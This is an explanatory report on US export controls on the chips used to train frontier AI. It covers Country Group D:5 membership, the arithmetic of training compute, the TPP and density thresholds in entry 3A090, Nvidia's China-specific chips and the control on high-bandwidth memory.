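# Country Group D:5 and US export controls on the hardware used to train frontier AI

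## What is Country Group D:5, and which countries are in it?

Country Group D:5 is the US export-control list of countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces the rules on exporting most civilian technology, keeps it as one column in a larger table of countries. The list has 21 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

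The list began as an arms control measure and had nothing to do with artificial intelligence. In October 2022 BIS restricted the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China, and since November 2023 it has relied largely on D:5 to define which buyers are restricted. These chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs, are used to train frontier AI models, meaning models at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. Whether a company may buy them, and on what terms, now depends partly on whether its home country is on the list.

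### What the export rules cover

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, including AI chips for commercial data centers. Weapons and other defense articles mostly fall under the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

The EAR apply to nearly everything inside the United States, to American goods anywhere in the world, and to some goods that foreign firms make with American parts or technology. If a distributor ships a server from California to a data center in Malaysia, that is an export. If the Malaysian operator then sells the server to a firm in China, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the operator instead sells it to a buyer in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer, a change of end user or end use within one foreign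 country. The EAR apply to all of these transactions, even when no American takes part.

Most American exports don't need a license, which is permission from BIS for a transaction. Whether an export needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. BIS sorts sensitive items into numbered entries on its Commerce Control List. AI chips and the servers containing them fall mainly under entries 3A090 and 4A090. Each entry has one or more reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. BIS's *Part 742* explains those reasons, and a companion table, the Country Chart, shows the destinations for which each reason triggers a license requirement. License exceptions let exporters ship without applying for a license if the transaction meets stated conditions.

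If an exporter has to apply for a license, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Officials start with no presumption for or against the application under case-by-case review, but under a presumption of denial they refuse it unless there is a strong reason to grant it.

BIS describes the chip rule it published on 19 November 2026 as covering "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", where earlier rules used "AI". The hardware is the same, because the new rule applies to items under 3A090 and 4A090. In its announcement, BIS still calls an older measure the "AI Diffusion Rule".

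### How the Country Groups work

Many license exceptions and review policies depend on lettered country lists, which BIS publishes as *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*. Group A consists of partners, and four of its columns track membership in the international arrangements that coordinate export controls on conventional arms, missiles, chemical and biological agents, and nuclear goods. Group B is a long list of countries eligible for several general license exceptions. Group C is empty. Group D contains countries of concern, and Group E covers state supporters of terrorism and countries under a unilateral US embargo: Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. A country can be in more than one group. Taiwan and Israel, for example, are in A, B and D.

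Group D has five columns, and a country can have a mark in any combination of them:

- D:1, national security
- D:2, nuclear
- D:3, chemical and biological
- D:4, missile technology
- D:5, US arms embargo

Venezuela's case shows what a change of country group does. In May 2019 BIS moved the country out of group B and into D:1 through D:4. According to BIS's *Revisions to Country Group Designations for Venezuela* (2019), exporters could no longer use three license exceptions for Venezuela, including the one for shipments of limited value. Seven more became narrower, including those for temporary exports, replacement parts and encryption products. BIS began reviewing applications to send national-security items there under the D:1 test, which allows a sale if BIS finds that the items are for civilian use or would not add significantly to the country's military potential. The D:2 and D:3 designations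 added license requirements for more nuclear, chemical and biological items, and D:4 restricted anything an exporter knows will go into certain rocket or drone programs.

Venezuela already had its D:5 mark, but that mark had different consequences. BIS created the D:5 column in 2013, when the government was moving less sensitive military equipment from the State Department's control to Commerce's and did not want the move to weaken US arms embargoes. For former munitions and spacecraft, a D:5 mark therefore rules out most license exceptions and requires BIS to review applications in line with State's embargo policy. BIS began using the column for AI chips only later.

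### Who decides the membership

Membership in D:5 follows section 126.1 of the ITAR (22 CFR 126.1), the State Department's list of countries to which it refuses arms exports. BIS does not choose the members itself, and under a note beneath its table, State's list controls wherever the two differ.

Cambodia has both joined and left D:5 this way. State imposed an arms embargo on it in December 2021, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Government Lifts Defense Trade Embargo on Cambodia*, and BIS added the matching D:5 mark, citing "deepening Chinese military influence in Cambodia" along with corruption and human rights abuses. The White House announced the end of the embargo on 26 October 2025, and State amended its list on 7 November. BIS did not delete its own mark until 3 February 2026, but it explained in *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) that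 no D:5 restrictions had applied to Cambodia once State had acted. Cambodia is still in D:1 and still subject to the controls on military end users. The law firm Fenwick cautions in *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* that many transactions with the country still need a license.

The table can also wrongly omit a country. The State Department (2021) added Ethiopia to section 126.1 in November 2021, with a policy of refusing arms licenses for certain end users there, but BIS's August 2026 table had Ethiopia in group B and not in group D. The Secretary of State decided to end that policy in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *State Department Issues Two New Rules Amending The ITAR* (2026). A rule removed Ethiopia from section 126.1 on 18 September, according to allAfrica's *USA Delists Ethiopia From Arms Embargo, Reversing 2021 Tigray War Time Ban* (2026), so the two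 lists now agree on Ethiopia.

State adds and removes countries for reasons of war, diplomacy and human rights, but each change also affects which countries fall under BIS's AI chip restrictions. Cambodian companies, for example, stopped being restricted chip buyers because the US wanted closer defense ties with Cambodia.

### The current members

Published lists of D:5 members disagree. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November rule, includes Cambodia among 24 countries. BIS's table, in a copy from August 2026, shows Cambodia with a single mark in group D. That mark is easy to misread because eight countries, including Haiti and Somalia, have only a D:5 mark. The February rule establishes that Cambodia's mark is D:1, so Cambodia is not a member of D:5.

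Two more of Katten's 24 countries do not belong in D:5. Yemen has three marks in group D but is absent from State's list, so none of the three can be a valid D:5 mark. Syria's case is less clear. State removed it from section 126.1 with effect from 1 October 2026, and Steptoe's *Important ITAR Update For Syria* (2026) noted in mid-October that BIS had not yet issued a companion rule. By the reasoning that BIS applied to Cambodia, Syria left D:5 on the day State's rule took effect. It remained in group E, which has much heavier controls, so the change did little for Syrian buyers.

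That leaves 21 countries. Hürriyet Daily News' *US removes Syria from arms export ban* (2026) names the seven that remain under State's general policy of denial. The other fourteen are on a second part of State's list, where the policy of denial has exceptions that differ by country. For Somalia, according to Mondaq, State may approve weapons meant solely to support certain authorized forces, including those of the European Union and Turkey.

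| Member of D:5 | State Department's arms policy | Marks in group D (of five) | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Denial with exceptions | 2 | B |
| Belarus | Denial | 5 | none |
| Burma (Myanmar) | Denial | 3 | none |
| Central African Republic | Denial with exceptions | 1 | B |
| China | Denial | 4 | none |
| Congo, Democratic Republic of the | Denial with exceptions | 1 | B |
| Cuba | Denial | 3 | E |
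| Eritrea | Denial with exceptions | 1 | B |
| Haiti | Denial with exceptions | 1 | B |
| Iran | Denial | 4 | E |
| Iraq | Denial with exceptions | 5 | none |
| Korea, North | Denial | 5 | E |
| Lebanon | Denial with exceptions | 3 | B |
| Libya | Denial with exceptions | 5 | none |
| Nicaragua | Denial with exceptions | 2 | none |
| Russia | Denial with exceptions | 5 | none |
| Somalia | Denial with exceptions | 1 | B |
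| South Sudan | Denial with exceptions | 1 | B |
| Sudan | Denial with exceptions | 1 | B |
| Venezuela | Denial | 5 | none |
| Zimbabwe | Denial with exceptions | 1 | B |

Cyprus is the one remaining uncertainty. It is on the State Department's list, but the department suspended its status from 1 October 2025 through 30 September 2026, continuing an earlier policy (State Department, 2025). The total of 21 assumes that the suspension will be extended again. If it is not, Cyprus would be the twenty-second member. BIS's table lists Cyprus among the partners in group A.

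The D:5 countries have little in common beyond the embargo. The State Department has revised the entries for seven of them (Haiti, Libya, Somalia, Sudan, South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic) to follow United Nations Security Council resolutions. Ten of the 21 are also in group B and so remain eligible for general license exceptions on ordinary goods. For AI chips, the embargo matters more than these differences. Katten reports that direct sales to any D:5 country face a presumption of denial, with a limited case-by-case route for lower-performance chips going to China or Macau. On paper, buyers in other D:5 countries, such as Haiti, don't have that route.

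### Why China is under an arms embargo

The US arms embargo on China began on 5 June 1989, when President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. Congress wrote the suspension into law in February 1990, in section 902 of the Foreign Relations Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1990 and 1991. The section halts export licenses for munitions until the president reports to Congress either that China has made specified political reforms or that ending the suspension is in the national interest. No president has ended the embargo as a whole. The ITAR section *Prohibited exports, imports, and sales to or from certain countries* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, listed China, Burma and Sudan as examples of countries under embargo.

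China is therefore in D:5 because of a human rights sanction more than thirty years older than the chip controls. Its listing is also harder to remove than Cambodia's was, because Congress wrote China's suspension into law and the State Department cannot end it merely by amending its own regulations.

### Macau and Hong Kong

Chip rules often name Macau alongside D:5 because Macau, although a Chinese territory, is a separate destination under the EAR. It has its own row in the Country Group table, with three marks in group D but none in D:5, so a rule that named only D:5 would not cover it. BIS extended the October 2022 chip controls to Macau in January 2023, citing the risk that buyers there would pass the goods on to the mainland. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) concerns companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent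 in "Country Group D:5 or Macau", wherever they operate. The January 2026 chip rule in the Federal Register likewise sets one joint ceiling on shipments to China and Macau.

Hong Kong needs no such mention because an export there is legally an export to China, and a company headquartered there is headquartered in a D:5 country. Until 2020, the EAR treated Hong Kong as a separate and more favored destination. President Trump ordered an end to that treatment in July 2020, after Beijing imposed a national security law on the city, and BIS removed Hong Kong from its lists of destinations that December. The Country Group table has no row for it today.

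### Which members matter for frontier AI

China is the only D:5 member with companies that train models near the frontier, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. The Russian bank Sber and internet company Yandex have built their own language models, but these are well behind the leading American and Chinese systems. No comparable effort is publicly known in any of the other nineteen countries.

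Russia, Iran and North Korea would have trouble buying these chips even if D:5 did not exist. Since April 2022, BIS has required a license for every item on the Commerce Control List that goes to Russia, and it refuses nearly all applications. The Treasury Department administers a comprehensive embargo on Iran. BIS requires a license to send North Korea almost anything except food and medicine. China faces no general trade embargo, and most American goods go there without a license. Its access to AI hardware depends on which chips the rules cover, which buyers count as Chinese, and which sales BIS approves.

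## Why would restricting chips limit a country's ability to train frontier AI?

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation, and only specialized chips can do that much in a reasonable time. The case for the controls is that limiting how many of these chips reach a country should limit how capable its models become, or at least delay them.

AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of the three for governments to control. Data, algorithms and finished models are information that many people can copy and use at once, so governments struggle to stop them from spreading. Chips are physical objects that a supplier can refuse to ship. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed, and large clusters are hard to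 hide because they fill data centers and draw a great deal of power.

The argument also depends on there being few suppliers. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, describes the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the world's leading AI chips, whichever company designed them. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Japan's Tokyo Electron makes equipment that coats silicon wafers for those machines. These firms also rely on American technology, which gives the US government a legal claim over many of their exports.

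BIS reasoned the same way in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025). It noted that developers often publish their models' basic designs and that rivals can reverse-engineer others. The valuable part is the numerical weights that training produces, and producing them takes large clusters of chips. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind this rule, but the older restrictions on China stayed in force.

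### How many chips a training run takes

One formula gives the number of chips a run needs:

computation = chips × speed × utilization × time

Computation is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and speed is how many operations one chip can do per second. Utilization is the share of that speed the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

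A training run of 5e26 operations (a 5 followed by 26 zeros) would need about 160,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to finish in 90 days. The H100, released in 2022, does about 9.9e14 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At 40% utilization, each chip does about 3.1e21 operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. At the 2022 price of $34,000 each, the chips would cost roughly $5.5 billion.

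The 5e26 figure is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, but companies rarely publish these numbers, and newer models may well have used more. Two informal estimates on the forum LessWrong are higher. One, under *My picture of the present in AI*, put Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud at about 1e27. The other, under *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gave 1.3e27 for the largest models of 2026. The first is based on the power capacity AI companies had in late 2025, so it estimates what they could have run rather than what they did run.

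Epoch AI estimated that xAI used 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4, equivalent to about 114,000 chips running for 90 days. That implies the chips averaged about 57% of their rated speed, higher than the 40% assumed in the example. Epoch AI warns that its inputs come from vague public statements by xAI, so the example's answer of 160,000 chips is rough.

The table below changes one part of the example at a time. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak speed but slower links between chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes utilization of 15% to 35% for runs on H800s, and the table uses the middle of that range. The A100 is Nvidia's flagship from 2020.

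| Change to the example | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| None (5e26 operations, H100s, 40% utilization, 90 days) | 160,000 |
| The run lasts 180 days | 80,000 |
| H800s at 25% utilization | 260,000 |
| A100s at 40% utilization | 515,000 |
| A run of 1.3e27 operations | 420,000 |
| A run of 3.6e25 operations | 12,000 |

Developers who train in 8-bit arithmetic get roughly twice the speed from an H100 and need about half as many.

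The last row gives the size of the training run for GLM-4-Plus, a model from Zhipu (now Z.ai). It was the largest Chinese run in a list Epoch AI compiled in 2025. Epoch AI inferred the size from the model's benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even with that error, a developer one generation behind needs far fewer chips than the leaders. Chip controls are therefore unlikely to stop a large country from training useful models, but they might keep it from training the largest ones.

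A developer short of chips can also run them for longer. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. But the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a cluster that matched the largest run in 90 days would need 450 days to match the largest run a year later. The largest run would have grown again by the time the cluster finished.

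### What developers do with the rest of their chips

The final training run, which produces the released model, takes up a small part of a developer's computing budget. Denain and Wu used estimates for OpenAI and the stock market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and for 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's over roughly the following year. Chips tend to sit idle more during experiments than during final runs, so the final runs' share of the computation performed was probably higher than their share of spending.

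Much of the remainder goes to experiments. A large run is too expensive to repeat, so developers test ideas at smaller scales before committing to one. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, calling these tests essential. Developers also use models to generate synthetic data for training other models. In reinforcement learning, they have a model attempt tasks many times and adjust it according to how well it did. This mostly involves running the model rather than updating it, and it keeps chips less busy than ordinary training does, so the same number of operations takes more chips.

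According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving its products. If final runs still took a tenth of the research half, they used about 5% of the total. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s, and xAI, now SpaceXAI, was using the equivalent of 615,000. The 160,000 chips in the example are about 9% of OpenAI's total and a quarter of xAI's.

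A country that gathered 160,000 H100s could copy one training run without matching the company behind it, because it would have few chips left to test which methods work or to serve the model to large numbers of people. Chip controls can therefore hold back a developer even if they never block a particular training run.

Regulators can't easily restrict training alone. Suppose BIS allowed a Chinese company to buy chips only for serving users. The company could serve users with the new chips and move its existing ones to training. Unless all of its existing chips were already training models, the condition would have little effect.

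### What the United States says it is trying to do

American officials have said the controls are mainly meant to slow China's military modernization and keep the United States ahead in AI.

BIS justified the October 2022 rule on military grounds. It found that advanced chips could help China modernize its armed forces, improve the calculations used to design and test weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and run surveillance programs that violate human rights. It expected Chinese military and intelligence services to use AI to plan and make decisions faster, and for autonomous systems that handle radar, jamming and signals intelligence.

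BIS made a broader military argument in December 2024, when it restricted HBM and more chipmaking equipment. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) cites China's policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to make civilian innovations also serve the armed forces. BIS argued that a Chinese chip industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers is a military concern in itself, because China's leaders want that industry to help build a world-class military by 2049. The rule mentions American technological leadership only in passing.

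BIS made US leadership an explicit goal in its January 2025 rule, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in which Congress declared that national security requires the United States to keep its lead in foundational technology. The agency wanted the largest clusters built in countries where it saw little risk of diversion, and it wanted to reduce the chance that China and the other D:5 countries would obtain the most advanced models. It also raised a largely separate concern that advanced models could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons, quoting President Biden's September 2024 speech to the United Nations, in which he warned of "novel pathogens" and "bioweapons".

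Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech three weeks before the October 2022 rule that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Earlier policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead.

Denying chips to the Chinese military and keeping a lead in frontier AI call for different controls. BIS wrote in January 2025 that its earlier rules reflected a judgment that Chinese military and intelligence services could benefit from even small quantities of advanced chips. If so, almost any sale is a problem, because a weapons laboratory running simulations might need only a few hundred. Keeping a lead in frontier AI depends on the total number of chips in China, so that aim allows some sales. Smugglers who supplied a weapons laboratory would therefore defeat the military aim but not the other, unless they also gave a Chinese company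 enough chips for a frontier run.

### Evidence of Chinese military use

Kyle Chan said in written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for both defense and offense, but public evidence about which chips and models they use is more limited.

Reuters reported in January 2024, based on public tender documents, that Chinese military bodies and state research institutes had bought small batches of restricted Nvidia chips. These purchases support BIS's worry about small quantities, but by the arithmetic above, the batches are much too small to train a frontier model.

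Chip controls do not prevent the military use of small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a version of Meta's open-weight Llama model to answer military questions. The model had 13 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single high-end chip. BIS did not require licenses for open-weight models even in its January 2025 rule.

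Neither report shows the Chinese military training a large model of its own. BIS relies more on China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which any chip in a Chinese company's data center might end up serving the armed forces. That inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a documented transfer. Sastry and colleagues also point out that some dangerous systems, including specialized military ones, need little compute, so limits on frontier training would leave them largely unaffected.

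### Ways around a shortage of chips

Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in compute would predict. Many Chinese developers have about a tenth of their leading American rivals' compute, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The compute used in frontier training runs is growing fivefold a year, so a tenfold gap equals about 17 months of growth. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023, so something other than compute has made up part of the difference.

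Better algorithms might make up for having fewer chips, because they get more capability out of each operation. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, credits Chinese developers in *Two Loops* (2026) with designs and training methods that have become standard across the industry. But American companies can use these methods too, and on more chips. Shared efficiency gains therefore let China reach a given level of capability sooner, while also letting American companies move further ahead.

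Shared methods would narrow the gap only if the gains from extra computation were shrinking, and some evidence suggests they are. Transformer noted that Grok 4's enormous training run did not make it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, though some observers blamed weaker algorithms at xAI. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* treats that as an exception to a long trend of larger runs. If smaller runs became the norm, the case for the controls would be much weaker.

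A country could also use older chips in larger numbers. Half a million A100s could in principle do the example run, though at their rated power they would draw about 1.8 times as much electricity as the H100s. A government might be willing to subsidize that power. But splitting a run across more chips also means more waiting for data, so the run would need more chips than the table shows. The larger obstacle is getting the chips, since BIS has restricted the A100 too since October 2022. Stocks bought before a restriction still help for a while. Epoch AI estimates that developers publish the last frontier model trained on a leading chip about 3.9 years after the chip's release, so a new control can take years to have its full effect.

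Developers can also copy a stronger model through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. This gives them some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without paying for it. Denain and Wu recount that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude this way. They reasoned that a company learning from the leaders should need fewer experiments and so use a larger share of its research compute for final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that prediction, but it falls to about 12% without its video models, and Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. Denain and Wu concluded that three companies were too few to settle the question.

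Distillation still requires chips to train and serve the copy, and it can't begin until the stronger model is available. It suits a country willing to stay a few months behind. Restricting chips does little to prevent distillation because the copying happens through ordinary access to the model, so companies such as Anthropic have to detect and shut down the accounts involved.

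## Which chips need a license, and how is the line drawn?

BIS restricts chips by technical limits rather than by name. Any chip that reaches the limits in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List falls under the entry, no matter which company designed it. BIS set the first limits in October 2022 and replaced them a year later, after Nvidia had designed chips to stay below them. In December 2024 it added a separate limit for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

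### The October 2022 test

Under the first test, a chip needed a license for China only if it met two conditions. Its computing power, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to be at least 4,800. It also had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting traffic in both directions over every connection except those to memory.

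Transfer speed matters because developers split a large model across thousands of chips, which sit idle while they wait for one another's results.

Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both conditions, with a computing score of 4,992 and links that carried 600 GB/s. The H100 met them easily. Nvidia responded with the A800 in late 2022 and the H800 in 2023, which kept the originals' computing speed but cut the links to 400 GB/s. The ordinary connection to the rest of the server added 64 GB/s for the A800 and 128 GB/s for the H800, for totals of 464 and 528 GB/s, both under the limit. The rule also covered chips that a customer could reprogram to exceed the limit, but Nvidia said buyers could not undo the change to the A800.

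These chips were still very good for training, because engineers can partly make up for the slower links by sending less data between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

The test was also hard to apply. Companies told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation", so two engineers could reach different scores for the same chip. In its October 2023 rule, BIS (2023) accepted that the calculation was ambiguous. It considered publishing a guide but rewrote the entry instead. It had also learned, from press reports, public comments and the intelligence agencies, that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training as the controlled ones.

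### The October 2023 test

The new test dropped transfer speed and relies on two numbers. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, then add a third) the chip can do per second. Neural networks consist mostly of these steps. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as chip makers do in their data sheets.

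BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the entry, gives the example of a chip that reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying operations per second by bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on one scale. Exporters must use the chip's theoretical peak speed, and if it supports several bit lengths, they use the one that gives the highest TPP. They leave out the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros.

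The second number is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The applicable area includes only processing dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind common in chips made since the mid-2010s. A designer therefore can't lower the density by attaching silicon from an older process.

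BIS added a density limit to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a company cut the H100 design into quarters. Each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit, but four of them would match an H100. Each would still have the H100's density of about 19, far over the density limit.

The two numbers place data-center chips in one of two tiers, 3A090.a for the most powerful and 3A090.b for the next group:

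| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Not covered | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Not covered | 3A090.b | 3A090.b | 3A090.a |
| 4,800 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

A data-center chip in 3A090.a needs a license to go to China. BIS created the lower tier for chips that a developer with enough money could still use to train large models. Exporters can ship these chips to D:5 countries or Macau without a license under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. They must first notify BIS of the planned shipment, and can proceed if BIS and other agencies do not object during a 25-day review. The exception excludes military buyers. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *Higher Fences And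 An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, described the lower tier as a "gray zone" whose chips BIS might restrict later.

The rules for consumer hardware are looser. Entry 3A090 does not cover a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers. Consumer chips at or above 4,800 qualify for the notification exception. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, so in late 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, with fewer active processing cores and a TPP of about 4,700. The 4090 D has a performance density of nearly 8, so it would fall under 3A090.a if Nvidia marketed it for data centers.

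Entry 4A090 covers servers and other computers that contain 3A090 chips. One commenter asked BIS to exempt computers with only one such chip. BIS refused because companies could then avoid the controls by building the chips into larger products. It does not apply the entry to specialized equipment such as network routers and DNA sequencers, which it does not class as general-purpose computers.

BIS has changed which destinations need a license more often than it has changed the cut-offs for chips. Its January 2025 rule, which it never enforced, extended the license requirement for 3A090.a chips to the whole world. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the November 2026 rule restored the earlier requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.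 Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS has also removed two license exceptions, AIA and LPP, which still appear in older copies of entry 3A090.

### Where Nvidia's China chips fall

The TPP of the H100 follows from its speed of 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

Nvidia's speed figure already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so it includes the formula's factor of 2. Dividing the H100's TPP by its die area of 814 square millimeters gives a performance density of 19.4. As a check, an expert in Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* equated 790 million TPP with nearly 50,000 H100s, or about 15,800 each.

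The table shows the same calculation for the chips Nvidia designed for China. Nvidia built the H20 from the H100's design, so the H20's density is calculated assuming both chips have the same die area.

| Chip | Links between chips (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 900 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Covered | 3A090.a |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Not covered | 3A090.a |
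| H800 | 400 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Not covered | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

The 2023 test covered the A800 and H800 because it measures computing power, which Nvidia had not reduced in those chips. Nvidia then cut computing power in the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368. That is 15% of the H100's TPP and 32 points below the 2,400 at which the H20 would have entered the lower tier. Because link speed no longer counted, Nvidia could give the H20 the same 900 GB/s links as the H100.

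BIS said in a 2023 reply to commenters that the revised 3A090 entry keeps the transfer-speed measure, but the text it adopted contains no such limit.

### Why the H20 could serve models well

TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads data from its memory. The H20 reads 4 terabytes per second, about 20% more than the H100's 3.35. It also has more memory, 96 gigabytes against the H100's 80.

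Memory bandwidth matters because a language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip normally has to read all the model's weights. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. For one user at a time, the limits are:

- H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 = about 48 tokens per second
- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 = about 57 tokens per second

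Each token takes roughly 140 billion operations, and the H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, enough for about 2,100 tokens. A chip serving one user therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory, so cutting its computing power barely slows it.

Companies reduce the waiting by serving many users at once, because the chip can read the weights once and use them for the whole group. In this example, the H20 runs out of computing power at about 37 simultaneous users, while the H100 can keep adding users well beyond that, so a busy service would get more from the H100. The H100 is also much faster at reading long prompts, because a chip can process all of a prompt's tokens together. In practice, the chip must also store and reread each user's conversation, which uses memory and bandwidth and limits the size of the groups. The H20's advantage is therefore clearest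 when a model writes long answers for relatively few users.

The H20 was much worse for training. A developer would need about 6.7 of them to match one H100, so the run of 160,000 H100s in the previous section would take more than a million H20s. At their rated power, they would draw nearly four times as much electricity as the H100s.

If the 2023 rule was meant to limit training, it worked fairly well against the H20. But a chip that is good at serving models is also useful for reinforcement learning, which the October 2023 test could not account for.

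In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that the H20 would now need a license. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The government later allowed some sales of the H20 and of the more powerful H200.

### The control on high-bandwidth memory

Export limits on processors don't stop a Chinese company from designing and making its own chips in China. But those chips need fast memory as much as Nvidia's do, and Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In December 2024 BIS restricted HBM exports too, and exporters had to comply from the end of that month. BIS reasoned that advanced AI models depend on HBM's capacity and bandwidth. A Chinese accelerator with slower memory would spend more time waiting for data, even if its processor matched the H100's.

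The control, entry 3A090.c, uses another density measure:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s ÷ area of the memory stack or package in square millimeters

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a license for China, Macau and the other D:5 countries if its bandwidth divided by its area is above 2 GB/s per square millimeter. A stack of HBM3, the generation in the H100, can transfer about 819 GB/s and covers roughly 120 square millimeters, so its density is nearly 7. BIS set the limit low enough to cover every type of HBM in production at the time. The limit also applies to memory that doesn't follow the industry's HBM standard, so a manufacturer can't avoid the control by selling a nonstandard product.

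This limit would be much harder to design around than the limits on processors. An HBM3 supplier would have to give up more than two-thirds of the bandwidth or more than triple the area, and either change would remove most of the reason to buy HBM. Nvidia only had to keep the H20 slightly below 2,400 TPP, and it could improve the features that BIS did not measure.

The memory control does not cover HBM packaged with a processor when the product's main function is processing. Nvidia could therefore keep selling the H20, which contained 96 gigabytes of HBM, in China for months after BIS restricted the same memory as a separate part. Chinese buyers could still get HBM inside American chips, but Chinese chip designers could no longer legally import it for their own. How much that hurts the designers depends on how much HBM they stockpiled beforehand and how soon Chinese factories can make enough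 of it.

### The trouble with a fixed line

Companies build products up to any limit a regulator publishes, which doesn't by itself mean the limit has failed, because its purpose is to define what they may sell. The 2022 test failed because Nvidia could reduce link speed in the A800 and H800 without losing much of the chips' value for training. The 2023 test did more of what BIS wanted, because Nvidia cut most of the H20's training performance to meet it.

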